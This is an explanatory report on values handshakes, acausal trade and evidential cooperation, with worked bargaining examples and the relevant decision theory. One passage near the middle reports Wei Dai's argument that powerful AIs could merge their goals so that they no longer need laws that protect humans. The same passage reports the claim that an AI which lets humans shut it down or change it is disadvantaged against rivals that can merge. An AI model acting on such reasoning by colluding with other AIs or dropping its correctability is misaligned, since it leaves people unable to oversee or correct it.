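# Values handshakes and acausal cooperation between civilizations with different values

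## The question and the ideas it rests on

A values handshake is an agreement between agents with different goals to replace those goals with a shared, weighted combination of them. Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents who can neither communicate with nor affect each other. Both ideas belong to decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. The people who write about them mostly have very powerful agents in mind, either whole civilizations or the artificial minds that might one day act for them.

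Scott Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) illustrates the problem with two machines. Humans build one whose goal is to convert the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build another whose goal is to convert it into thumbtacks. The two spread outward until they meet, and metal used for one product cannot be used for the other. If they fight, each risks annihilation and diverts resources from production to arms. War may leave even the winner vulnerable to a third party, and a loser with nothing left to protect might destroy everything they were fighting over. Fighting is also unnecessary if both machines can foresee who would win. Now suppose that they never meet, because they are in different universes or too far apart for any signal to pass between them. They then have no war to avoid, but each may control things that are nearly worthless to itself and very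 valuable to the other.

Two civilizations with different values could cooperate in three ways. If they meet, they can merge their goals in a values handshake, in which both rewrite themselves into a single successor that pursues both goals in agreed proportions. In Alexander's example, the successor makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a ratio of 60 to 40. If they never meet but can predict each other in detail, they can trade by prediction, also called acausal trade, in which each does the other a favour because it predicts that the other will do the same if and only if it does. If they can't predict each other in detail but reason in much the same way, they can cooperate by correlation, in which each treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. Cooperation by correlation among distant civilizations is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) and was formerly called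 multiverse-wide superrationality.

### Utility functions and orthogonal values

A utility function provides a scale for measuring what either machine gains from a deal. It gives every outcome a number, and the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher average. Suppose the thumbtack machine assigns 0 to getting nothing, 50 to half a galaxy and 100 to a whole one. It then prefers a 60 per cent chance of a whole galaxy, which averages 60, to half a galaxy for certain. Multiplying every number by ten and adding seven changes the values of the two options to 607 and 507, but the machine still makes exactly the same choices, so the new scale describes it just as well.

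A utility function is therefore fixed except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. This is harmless for a single agent, but anyone who wants to add two agents' goals together has to choose an exchange rate first, because neither machine's behaviour shows how many thumbtack units equal one paperclip unit. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, the main text on cooperation by correlation, Oesterheld (2017) acknowledges this difficulty at the outset and assumes comparable units until he reaches the terms of the compromise.

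Oesterheld also defines orthogonal values: goals so unrelated that a benefit to one is, on average, neutral for the other. The paperclip machine, for example, is indifferent to thumbtacks except for the metal they use. A machine that wanted to melt paperclips down would have an opposed goal, not an orthogonal one. Two machines with orthogonal values compete for metal if they share a galaxy, but not if they are in separate universes. In that case, a machine that does the other a favour gives up whatever it could have made for itself, and on average nobody else loses anything.

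### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

Even a small favour uses some of the giver's resources, which makes cooperation harder. The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, credits Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation with discovering it in 1950, and Albert W. Tucker with naming it. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. In the version in Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985), the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's money first.

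| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | $3, $3 | $0, $5 |
| **Defect** | $5, $0 | $1, $1 |

Defecting earns $5 instead of $3 if the other player cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if the other player defects. Game theorists call defection dominant because it earns more whatever the other player does. If the other player cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating earns 3*q* dollars on average and defecting earns 1 + 4*q*, which is more whatever *q* is. Both players can reason this way, so both defect and earn $1 each, although they would have earned $3 each if both had cooperated.

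When the same two people play many rounds of a game, each can punish a defection in the next round, so even entirely selfish players may do better by cooperating. A one-shot game has no next round, so players can't punish a defection this way. Civilizations that can never affect one another are in an extreme case of a one-shot game, since none will even learn what the others did.

### Copies, predictors and rival theories of choice

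The argument from dominance looks weaker when the other player is an exact copy of you, in an identical room, facing an identical choice. If you both decide deterministically, your copy does whatever you do, so two of the four outcomes in the table cannot happen. Either you both cooperate and get $3 each, or you both defect and get $1 each. Defection still dominates, though, because your choice has no effect on what happens in the other room.

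Philosophers disagree about what to do here because they disagree about what makes a choice good. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act whose effects are best. Your choice does not affect the copy's decision, so a follower of CDT defects. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act that would be the best news about how things are and will be. Cooperating is better news than defecting because it means that the copy cooperates too, so a follower of EDT cooperates.

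With these payoffs, the players need not be exact duplicates for EDT to favour cooperating, but a vague resemblance is not enough. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as you with probability *p*, whichever choice you make. Under EDT, cooperating has an expected value of 3*p* dollars and defecting has an expected value of 5 − 4*p* dollars, so cooperating is better when *p* exceeds five sevenths, or about 71 per cent.

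CDT and EDT also disagree about Newcomb's problem, which has a predictor in place of a copy. Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969, and Martin Gardner took it up in 1973 (Fourny 2017). A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a highly reliable predictor foresaw that you would take only the opaque box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would take both. The contents are fixed before you choose, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes, which adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. A follower of EDT takes only the opaque box, because people who do so get more on average. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, they average $990,000, while people who take both average $11,000.

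Functional decision theory is a newer proposal that gives the same answer as EDT in both cases. An agent following it chooses what its decision procedure should output, taking into account every place that procedure runs, whether in the agent's own head, in a copy's head, or in the predictor's model of the agent. The theory differs from EDT when an act is only a symptom of something, as when one gene causes both a habit and a disease. Oesterheld takes no side among these theories, because cooperation by correlation works under most of the alternatives to CDT.

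Cooperation by correlation does not work under CDT, and CDT has the larger following. In a survey of professional philosophers that Bourget and Chalmers published in 2014, about 30 per cent favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 20 per cent favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory leaned further towards taking both. Experiments can't settle the dispute either. Oesterheld finds the case against CDT much stronger, but concedes that if he cooperated with his copy and collected the money, a follower of CDT would reply that the copy was going to cooperate anyway and that he could have had more by defecting. The two sides would agree about everything that happened but disagree about what would have happened if he had chosen differently. A reader who sides with CDT has reason to reject cooperation by correlation from the start.

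### Updatelessness and counterfactual mugging

Opponents of CDT also disagree among themselves about whether to choose in light of everything one now knows or to follow the policy one would have picked before knowing it. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) introduced the case that most writers use. Omega, a stock character in these puzzles who never lies and predicts people perfectly, has tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You knew nothing of this before the toss, and you will never see Omega again. You must decide whether to pay.

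Once the coin has landed against you, paying just loses $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying loses $100 half the time and gains $10,000 half the time, for an average gain of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing earns nothing. If you had heard about the game in advance, you would have wanted to commit yourself to paying, and Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which refusing costs you $1,000. He also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in almost every branch of a quantum multiverse, so you can't justify paying by assuming that other versions of you collect the prize.

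An updateless agent pays because it follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its own position. It still uses what it learns. Oesterheld gives the example of an apple that turns out to taste foul. Anyone who had to fix a policy before the first bite would choose to throw a foul apple away and eat a good one, so the updateless agent throws it away, as anyone else would. The two ways of deciding lead to different choices only in unusual cases. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists followers of both CDT and EDT among those who refuse to pay in the one-off game, since once the coin shows tails, paying neither causes anything good nor gives evidence of anything good.

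Intuitions about this puzzle are weak evidence. According to its entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion took place, most people say they would pay if they imagine that Omega often makes such offers. That sounds more like ordinary prudence about repeated dealings than a commitment to updatelessness. One of the replies to Nesov raises a better objection. Imagine a second being who pays $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If *p* is the chance of meeting this being instead of Omega, a policy of paying earns $4,950 × (1 − *p*) on average and a policy of refusing earns $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only while *p* is below about one third. The updateless agent therefore needs defensible odds for everything it might have met, assessed as if it had met nothing yet. Those odds are hard to give for a civilization asking which other civilizations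 might have existed, even if they may seem easy to give in Omega's case.

The game matters even though nobody will play it, because powerful agents have, in a sense, already won the coin flip. Alexander retells the puzzle with $5 and $1,000,000, then imagines a poor man applying it to a rich one. The poor man says that before fate decided which of them would be rich, he resolved to help the rich man if their places were reversed, provided that the rich man would have helped him, and he asks for help now. Alexander grants that this passes over some complications, such as whether the poor man can really predict the rich one and whether he made the resolution beforehand. If the reasoning holds, though, a strong civilization may have grounds to help a weak one that can do nothing for it in return.

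CDT agents can achieve some of this cooperation by making commitments early. Suppose Omega announces this morning that it will copy you tonight, and that you and your copies will play a game like the prisoner's dilemma tomorrow. A resolution to cooperate made today would causally influence what every copy does, and Oesterheld argues that a CDT agent would make it. But nobody in a distant galaxy will be copied from that agent, so no resolution it makes now affects what they do, and CDT gives it no reason to make one for their sake. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a critical commentary on Alexander's essay, argues that a machine built to follow CDT would improve itself into an amended form of CDT and not into an updateless agent, and that universes under such machines would therefore stay outside any acausal trade, however capable the machines were.

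### The case for a large world

Acausal cooperation between civilizations matters only if other civilizations exist. A large world is a universe or multiverse big enough to contain many civilizations that can never affect one another. Physicists have arrived at several versions of this idea for reasons unrelated to decision theory.

The simplest version is that space goes on forever. Nobody can see whether it does, because light from beyond a certain distance has not had time to reach Earth since the Big Bang. This explanation comes from *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a short account of Oesterheld's paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that works on reducing suffering. Oesterheld quotes the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who in 2003 called infinite space the simplest and most popular model. On another theory, eternal inflation, new universes keep forming like bubbles, with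 different physical constants and even different numbers of dimensions. A universe that expands and collapses without end would also suffice, since each cycle could produce civilizations cut off from all the others.

The Everett or many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is more contentious. On this view, every possible outcome of a quantum measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Oesterheld cites informal polls that put support among physicists between 10 and 50 per cent. One old difficulty is explaining why, if every outcome happens, the chance of seeing a given one should equal the square of its amplitude, as it does under the Born rule. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, try to explain this through the uncertainty of an observer who has already split but does not yet know which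 branch they are in. Everett branches that split off tomorrow will contain successors of today's agent, so even a follower of CDT could commit now to cooperating with them.

The most speculative version is that every logically possible world exists. Alexander builds on Tegmark's form of this view, in which universes are mathematical objects and simpler ones exist "more". Oesterheld says physicists rarely discuss such views. They also create a problem for decision-making, because if everything possible happens somewhere regardless of what we do, no action seems better than any other.

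Cooperation by correlation doesn't require an exotic multiverse, since a sufficiently large ordinary space already contains the agents it needs. CLR suggests that most experts may favour an infinite multiverse of some sort, but offers no survey in support. Oesterheld points out that someone who gives a large world only a 50 per cent chance should still weigh that possibility heavily, because the stakes are far higher if their choice is correlated with countless similar choices elsewhere. This reasoning fails for people who care about average welfare, because their influence is greatest if the world is small.

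If the world already contains infinite good and infinite bad, nothing anyone does changes the totals, so all acts seem to rank equal. CLR replies that this problem would undermine every ethics that adds up consequences across the world, so it isn't specific to cooperation with distant agents. This is a fair defence, but it leaves the problem unsolved, and such cooperation appeals mainly to people who hold that kind of ethics.

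### How the idea developed

The argument that similar reasoners should cooperate was in print by the late 1970s, and Hofstadter popularized it in his *Scientific American* column of June 1983. He had asked twenty friends to each choose one move, C (cooperate) or D (defect), to play in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter held that rational players must all reach the same answer, just as any two schoolchildren must if they correctly divide 507 by 13, so the only question was whether a rational person would prefer everyone to cooperate or everyone to defect. He called people who reason this way, and who count on one another to do so, superrational.

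To Hofstadter's disappointment, fourteen of his twenty friends defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. Robert Axelrod, whose research had shown how well cooperation does in repeated games, defected without a qualm. None of the cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter quotes gave his argument. One had flipped a coin, and another didn't want to go on record as a defector. A columnist's friends are hardly a representative sample, but the result fits Oesterheld's impression that people seldom reason superrationally in daily life. The result also bears on how to put the argument. Hofstadter relied on the players' common rationality, but Oesterheld prefers to rely on similarity between their ways of deciding, which can be a matter of degree and doesn't require an authority to certify that everyone is rational.

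Gary Drescher discussed the idea in part of a chapter of *Good and Real* (2006), where he called it subjunctive reciprocity and used it to justify altruistic behaviour. He saw that it applies even when the beneficiary cannot return the favour. The book also discusses the Everett interpretation, but Drescher never connected the two topics, and his examples are all set on Earth.

The discussion extended to other worlds in 2009, when Nesov remarked on LessWrong that possible worlds can trade with each other. In a reply that Issawiki quotes, someone asked whether all sufficiently intelligent agents in all possible worlds should then strike one global bargain and adopt a single compromise set of preferences. The exchange outlines a values handshake between agents who never meet but gives no rule for setting its terms. Paul Almond in 2010 and Nick Bostrom in 2014 mentioned cooperation with other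 civilizations in passing.

Oesterheld's 2017 paper was the first long treatment of cooperation by correlation on that scale. It required agents only to be similar, rather than to simulate each other as in acausal trade, so the idea could apply to humans, who cannot simulate anybody. Alexander's essay followed on 1 April 2018, a date he chose so he could always claim to be joking. It starts with the machines that make paperclips and thumbtacks and ends with the superintelligences of all universes merged into one, whose goal is the moral law.

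## How two rival powers could merge their goals

*The Hour I First Believed* argues for a values handshake on the grounds that war would be destructive and that the two machines can foresee how it would end. Suppose both give the paperclip machine a 60 per cent chance of victory. Alexander proposes that they design a successor together and weight each machine's goals in it by that machine's strength or chance of winning, here 60 to 40.

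The idea of merging goals is older than the term "values handshake". Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list, suggested that two AIs could build a third to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, then give it everything they owned. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argued that rivals should settle roughly according to each side's odds of winning. He credits the political scientist James Fearon with observing that two states with perfect information should always prefer such a settlement to a war.

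Yet people and animals do fight. Tomasik points out that two evenly matched bull seals with a harem of 100 cows between them could take 50 each and avoid injury. He tentatively suggests that they fight instead because estimating the odds may be harder than fighting to find out, or because the two sides may estimate them differently or have reasons to bluff. Alexander's machines avoid these problems because he assumes that they predict well and agree on the odds.

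Some agents would also turn down a fair share of the territory. Tomasik imagines one that wants to build a single happy brain and values it by the square of its size. Half the available matter is worth only a quarter as much to this agent as all of it, so it prefers an even chance of everything to a guaranteed half. It still has no reason to prefer a war to a lottery with the same odds, since a lottery destroys nothing. Two such agents could build a successor that draws a random number and then serves whichever agent wins.

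### Fighting, dividing and merging in numbers

An example invented for this report shows how much each arrangement produces. The two machines meet in a region with 50 units of iron and 50 of brass. A unit of iron makes two paperclips or one thumbtack, and a unit of brass makes one paperclip or two thumbtacks. Each machine's utility is the number of its own product that exists.

If they go to war, the fighting destroys a fifth of everything and leaves 40 units of each metal. The winner can make 80 of its product from the metal that suits it and 40 from the other, for a total of 120. The paperclip machine has a 60% chance of winning, so it expects 0.6 × 120 = 72 paperclips, while the thumbtack machine expects 0.4 × 120 = 48 thumbtacks. These figures are the disagreement point, which is what each party can expect without a compromise.

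If they divide each metal 60-40 instead, the paperclip machine gets 30 units of each and makes 90 paperclips, while the thumbtack machine gets 20 units of each and makes 60 thumbtacks. Both do a quarter better than they would by fighting, and the whole gain comes from metal that the war would have destroyed. A war that did no damage would have given them 0.6 × 150 = 90 and 0.4 × 150 = 60 on average, the same as the division. Tomasik makes the same point about any two risk-neutral agents competing for the same resources. A risk-neutral agent values a guaranteed two thirds of the resources the same as a two-thirds chance of getting all of them.

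Now suppose they merge into a successor that maximizes a compromise utility function, a weighted sum of their utility functions that both have agreed to. With the weights at 0.6 and 0.4, it maximizes 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks. A unit of iron adds 1.2 to this total as two paperclips but only 0.4 as one thumbtack. A unit of brass adds 0.6 as one paperclip and 0.8 as two thumbtacks. The successor therefore turns all the iron into paperclips and all the brass into thumbtacks, making 100 of each.

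| Arrangement | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| War at 60-40 odds, on average | 72 | 48 |
| Each metal divided 60-40 | 90 | 60 |
| The same division, then a swap of 20 iron for 20 brass | 110 | 80 |
| Merger with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Merger with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 150 | 0 |

### What merging adds to division and trade

The merger produces more than the division, but the comparison is unfair because it ignores trade. After the division, the thumbtack machine has 20 units of iron and the paperclip machine has 30 units of brass, and each uses that metal inefficiently. If they swap 20 units of iron for 20 of brass, the paperclip machine has 50 units of iron and 10 of brass and makes 110 paperclips. The thumbtack machine has 40 units of brass and makes 80 thumbtacks.

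This outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The merger's 100 and 100 is also Pareto optimal, so the two differ only in whom they favour. The stronger machine would choose to divide and trade, since that gets it 110 paperclips rather than the merger's 100.

Alexander gives two reasons for preferring a merger to a treaty that splits the universe. First, the successor can put every resource to its best use without trading. Trade reaches the same standard of efficiency in the example, so the only advantage here is avoiding the burden of trading itself. Second, a merged power would present a united front to any third party that threatened it.

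Dai analysed the costs of trade by comparing the two AIs to two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. Companies that merge avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, which are losses from managers serving their own interests instead of the owners'. A successor built to pursue the agreed goal would have no interests of its own, so Dai expected AIs to find merging much more attractive than companies do. The two AIs would have to check the successor only once, while building it, although this assumes they can check it at all.

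Dividing and trading would give the stronger machine 110 paperclips, before any losses from haggling, policing the treaty and guarding the border. If those losses exceed one eleventh of its output, or about 9 per cent, it prefers the 100 paperclips it would get from the merger. If each machine loses a tenth, division with trade yields 99 paperclips and 72 thumbtacks, and both machines do better by merging. They could also merge on other terms, including ones that yield the full 110 paperclips and 80 thumbtacks without the losses from remaining separate powers.

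Distance makes trade harder. Tomasik considers a federation spanning the Virgo Supercluster, which is about 110 million light years across. Even if its most distant members sent their representatives as signals at the speed of light, they would take 55 million years to reach a congress at the centre, and the result would take another 55 million to come back. A trillion years would allow only about 10,000 rounds of negotiation. He suggests that factions could instead agree on a compromise before they expand, then spread it evenly as they go. This would also stop any faction from cheating by settling more than its share.

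Tomasik, however, doubts that any digital mind can keep its goals intact for billions of years. A merger removes the burden of having rivals, but it is more exposed to this risk than a division is. If the only successor drifts from the agreed goal, both parents lose everything they bargained for. Under a treaty between separate powers, the thumbtack machine's half is unharmed if the paperclip machine's goals change.

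Dai thought the savings might be large enough for any society of AIs to merge voluntarily into a single agent. Minds that couldn't merge physically could each adopt the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to enforce the agreement. He noticed that this process might stall when only two groups remained, because no third party would be left.

Dai returned to the subject in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, arguing that humans could lose from such mergers. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that humans could live comfortably among far more capable machines if the machines needed laws to keep the peace among themselves and applied the same laws to humans, but machines that merged would not need such laws. Dai also argued that an AI that lets a human shut it down or change it could not merge with one that doesn't, because their successor could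 not keep the first AI's relation to that human. An obedient machine would then be at a disadvantage against rivals that could merge.

### Why a weight is not a share

The weights set how much each paperclip or thumbtack counts, not its share of the output. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the successor made equal numbers of paperclips and thumbtacks. If the weights were 0.7 and 0.3, a unit of brass would add 0.7 as a paperclip and only 0.6 as two thumbtacks, so the successor would use the brass for paperclips as well, making 150 paperclips and no thumbtacks.

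In general, let *w* be the weight on paperclips and 1 − *w* the weight on thumbtacks. The successor uses iron for paperclips when 2*w* > 1 − *w*, which means *w* is above one third. It uses brass for paperclips when *w* > 2(1 − *w*), which means *w* is above two thirds. Any weight between one third and two thirds therefore gives 100 of each product. If *w* falls even slightly below one third, the successor makes only thumbtacks, and if it rises even slightly above two thirds, it makes only paperclips.

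The odds of victory therefore cannot simply serve as the weights. If the paperclip machine had a 70 per cent chance of winning, the thumbtack machine would still expect 0.3 × 120 = 36 thumbtacks from a war, so it would reject a successor that made none.

Tomasik imagines a paperclip maximizer with twice the power of a staple maximizer, and adds their goals with weights of 2 and 1. If the same metal makes either product equally well, an agent with the combined goal would make only paperclips, rather than devote two thirds of the resources to them as he concludes. He recognizes, however, that relative power alone cannot settle the terms. Suppose someone invents a staple that holds paperclips inside it. The staple maximizer would have no reason of its own to include the paperclips, but it could offer to do so in return for more than a third of the metal.

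Even with the right weights, several outcomes may tie for best. When *w* is exactly two thirds, the successor gives the same score to every use of the brass, including 100 of each product, the 110 paperclips and 80 thumbtacks that the machines reached by trading, and 150 paperclips with no thumbtacks. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, a mathematical study of how two parties could jointly control a machine, lists this among the problems he leaves unsolved. Some of the tied outcomes may also be worse for one party than having no deal. A thumbtack machine that expects 48 thumbtacks from a war would reject any outcome with more than 126 paperclips, because too little brass would be left for 48 thumbtacks. Critch suggests breaking the ties by altering the utility functions slightly, which would leave the parties slightly worse off.

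### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Since weights give such awkward results, the parents might prefer to give the successor a fixed ratio as its goal. The successor could aim to make as many complete sets as possible, each with three paperclips and two thumbtacks. In the example, it would make 112.5 paperclips and 75 thumbtacks, which is a true 60-40 mix, Pareto optimal, and better than war for both parents.

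The successor may refuse a gamble that both parents want it to take. Suppose it can exchange this output for a coin flip that yields either 300 paperclips and no thumbtacks or 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Each parent would expect 150 of its own product, so both would want the successor to accept. The successor would refuse because neither outcome contains a complete set.

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that only a weighted sum reliably avoids such conflicts. His aggregation theorem assumes that each party, and whoever decides on their behalf, maximizes expected utility. Four conditions on an agent's preferences guarantee that it does, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain:

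- The agent can compare any two gambles.
- Its rankings are transitive, so if it ranks *A* at least as high as *B* and *B* at least as high as *C*, it ranks *A* at least as high as *C*.
- Adding the same chance of a third gamble to two others does not change which of them is better.
- No outcome is infinitely better or worse than another.

The theorem also requires a Pareto condition. If every party finds one gamble at least as good as another, the joint decision-maker must too, and if one party also strictly prefers it, the joint decision-maker must strictly prefer it as well. Given these assumptions, the joint utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones, plus an arbitrary constant.

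Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove this with fruit shared between two people, and their method also works for paperclips and thumbtacks. Let *V*(*c*, *t*) be the value that the successor assigns to a world with *c* paperclips and *t* thumbtacks, with *V*(0, 0) = 0. We then compare two coin flips. The first gives both the *c* paperclips and the *t* thumbtacks on heads and nothing on tails. The second gives only the paperclips on heads and only the thumbtacks on tails.

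In either coin flip, the paperclip machine has an even chance of *c* paperclips and the thumbtack machine has an even chance of *t* thumbtacks. Both machines are indifferent between the flips, so by the Pareto condition the successor must be too. Thus ½*V*(*c*, *t*) = ½*V*(*c*, 0) + ½*V*(0, *t*), and doubling both sides gives *V*(*c*, *t*) = *V*(*c*, 0) + *V*(0, *t*). When only paperclips are at stake, the successor must rank gambles exactly as the paperclip machine does, so *V*(*c*, 0) is that machine's utility multiplied by some positive number. The same holds for thumbtacks, and the two multipliers are the weights.

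The theorem leaves the size of the weights open. Suzuki's *A Measurement-Theoretic Modification of Harvey's Aggregation Theorem* sets out a version in which every weight must be greater than zero, but one could still be a million times another. The weights also depend on the parties' units. If the paperclip machine counted boxes of ten instead of single clips, the successor would need a weight of 6 per box to behave as it did with a weight of 0.6 per clip. Bargaining theory addresses how to choose the weights fairly.

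Harsanyi claimed to have found a new foundation for utilitarianism, but the economist Amartya Sen replied that Harsanyi's theorems had hardly any bearing on it (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2018). As Greaves (2016) explains in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi may have shown that overall good is a sum of numbers representing people's choices between gambles, but he had not connected those numbers to well-being. This gap does not prevent a handshake, because the machines only need a goal that both will accept, and their choices between gambles show what they will accept. It does weaken Alexander's further claim that a merger of all superintelligences would have the moral law as its goal.

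Critics also attack the theorem's assumptions. Some, according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, accept the Pareto condition for outcomes that are certain but reject it for gambles. Others reject the rule about adding the same chance of a third gamble, often because they care about fairness. If two people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, many of us would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them, but a weighted sum ranks the toss no higher.

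In a handshake, the Pareto condition is easy to defend because the parents have no reason to approve one design if another would be better for both. The assumption that the successor must maximize expected utility needs more support, since the parents care about what they get, not about how coherent their successor's preferences are.

Critch reaches much the same conclusion without that assumption. He requires only that the successor can draw a random number at the start and use it to choose a policy, which is a rule for how to act after any sequence of observations. Each policy can be plotted as a point on a graph that shows how much each parent expects to get from it. Because the successor can randomize, the points fill a shape with no dents. You can therefore draw a straight line through any point on the outer edge so that the whole shape lies on one side of the line, and the line's slope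 gives a pair of weights. Every Pareto optimal policy therefore maximizes some weighted sum of what the parents expect to get.

### When the parents have different beliefs

So far the two parent machines have disagreed only about what to make, but what each expects also depends on its beliefs. Critch gives an example in which the parties disagree about facts as well. A robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which is a bet on the colour, but no robot with fixed weights can follow this policy. For most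 weights, such a robot does the same thing whatever colour it sees. Even when a tie gives it some choice, Alice or Bob expects less than 27.

The general result is that a successor with a Pareto optimal policy must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and must shift weight over time towards whichever party better predicts what the successor observes. After each observation, the successor multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had given to that observation.

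Suppose the paperclip and thumbtack machines start with equal weights, and the successor then observes something to which the paperclip machine had given a probability of 0.8 and the thumbtack machine 0.2. Multiplying each machine's weight by its probability gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which become weights of 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to add up to one. A second observation to which they had given the same probabilities would move the weights to about 0.94 and 0.06. If the parties share all their beliefs, every observation multiplies both weights by the same factor, so the rescaled weights don't change and Harsanyi's formula applies.

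In the example with iron and brass, the successor would make 100 of each product with equal weights. The shift raises the weight on paperclips to 0.8, above the two-thirds threshold, so the successor makes 150 paperclips and no thumbtacks. If it had observed the opposite, which the thumbtack machine thought 80 per cent likely, it would have made 150 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Before the observation, each parent therefore expects 0.8 × 150 = 120 of its own product, more than the 100 it would get from a successor with fixed equal weights.

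Dai originally proposed that the successor average its parents' beliefs as well as their utility functions. Critch's result undermines the averaging of beliefs. With equal weights, a successor that averaged both would make 100 of each product whatever it observed, and both parents would expect to get less than they would from a bet.

The bet may not be a real improvement. If the true chance of the first observation is *q*, the parents will get on average 150*q* paperclips and 150(1 − *q*) thumbtacks. These can't both exceed 100, so at least one parent must be wrong about its expected gain. The bet is Pareto optimal only according to the parents' conflicting beliefs, and someone who cared about both goals and knew the true odds would prefer the successor with fixed weights.

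Very rational parties might not disagree for long. Critch assumes that each already knows what the other believes, has taken it into account, and still disagrees. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she should treat his opinion as evidence, and she might even give up some weight in exchange for his information. Tomasik expects rational agents to also recognize that their starting assumptions are partly accidents of upbringing, and so adopt common ones. Robert Aumann proved that people who start from common assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot continue to disagree. Tomasik admits that not everyone accepts this view of rationality. Two machines built in different galaxies might also have little in common to start from.

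A disagreement about who would win the war could prevent a handshake. Suppose each machine is 90 per cent sure that it would win. Each expects 0.9 × 120 = 108 of its product from fighting, and no division or merger with fixed weights can give both of them that much. A bet could still prevent the war. If both accept a simulated battle as an accurate test, they can agree that the successor will serve only the winner, and each will then expect 0.9 × 150 = 135.

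The successor follows one instruction, which its parents set at the start: choose the policy that maximizes half the paperclips the paperclip machine would expect plus half the thumbtacks the thumbtack machine would expect. Its weights on paperclips and thumbtacks shift with the evidence, but every shift follows from that instruction. The successor's policy is therefore fixed, although its goal would seem to an outside observer to change, because it may rank the same outcomes differently after each observation.

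Critch also shows that the successor behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that is unsure which of two hypotheses is true. Each hypothesis combines one machine's beliefs about how the world works with the claim that its product, paperclips or thumbtacks, is the right thing to make. The weights then act as probabilities, and evidence about the world counts as evidence about what is worth making. Critch calls this interpretation a bit unnatural because it uses a made-up variable to tie facts to values. He speculates that a person who reasoned this way might feel that they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

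The parents need the successor to change the weight it gives each parent's goals as it learns. If it learned from an observation but went back to equal weights, it would make 100 of each product and cancel a bet that both parents had wanted. To honour the bet, it must follow the policy they chose beforehand, as an updateless agent would, even when this leaves one parent with nothing.

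## Whether a merger could be verified and kept

A merger helps both civilizations only if they keep to it, so neither can be free to rewrite the successor afterwards or hold back the means to overthrow it. States have a similar problem with treaties. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders ever fight when some settlement would leave both sides better off.

In his illustration, two parties can share $100 if they agree on a split. Either can go to war instead, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31. Likewise, the paperclip machine expects 72 paperclips from fighting and the thumbtack machine expects 48 thumbtacks, so any division that gives the paperclip machine between 48 and 68 per cent of each metal suits both.

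Fearon finds three reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach such a bargain. They may have private information and a motive to lie about it, they may be unable to bind themselves to a deal, or what they want may be impossible to divide.

### Secrets, broken promises and indivisible prizes

When both sides are confident of winning, as with the two machines that were each 90 per cent sure of victory, there can be no division that satisfies them both. Fearon argues that rational leaders should distrust such optimism, because they know that the other side has secrets too. In principle they could share what they know, agree on a single estimate and settle. But a state gains by exaggerating its strength or its willingness to fight. A weak state would make whichever announcement wins the most concessions as readily as a strong one would, so a rival learns nothing from it. A signal is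 informative only if a bluffer would hesitate to send it, and such signals, like mobilizing troops, often create a real risk of war.

Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about the Russian forces and knew more about its own untested army, but it couldn't use this to get a better offer. The Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

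An AI might avoid half of this difficulty by letting a rival examine its workings, which would expose a bluff. But an inspection that proves strength may also reveal a weakness, as it would have for Japan.

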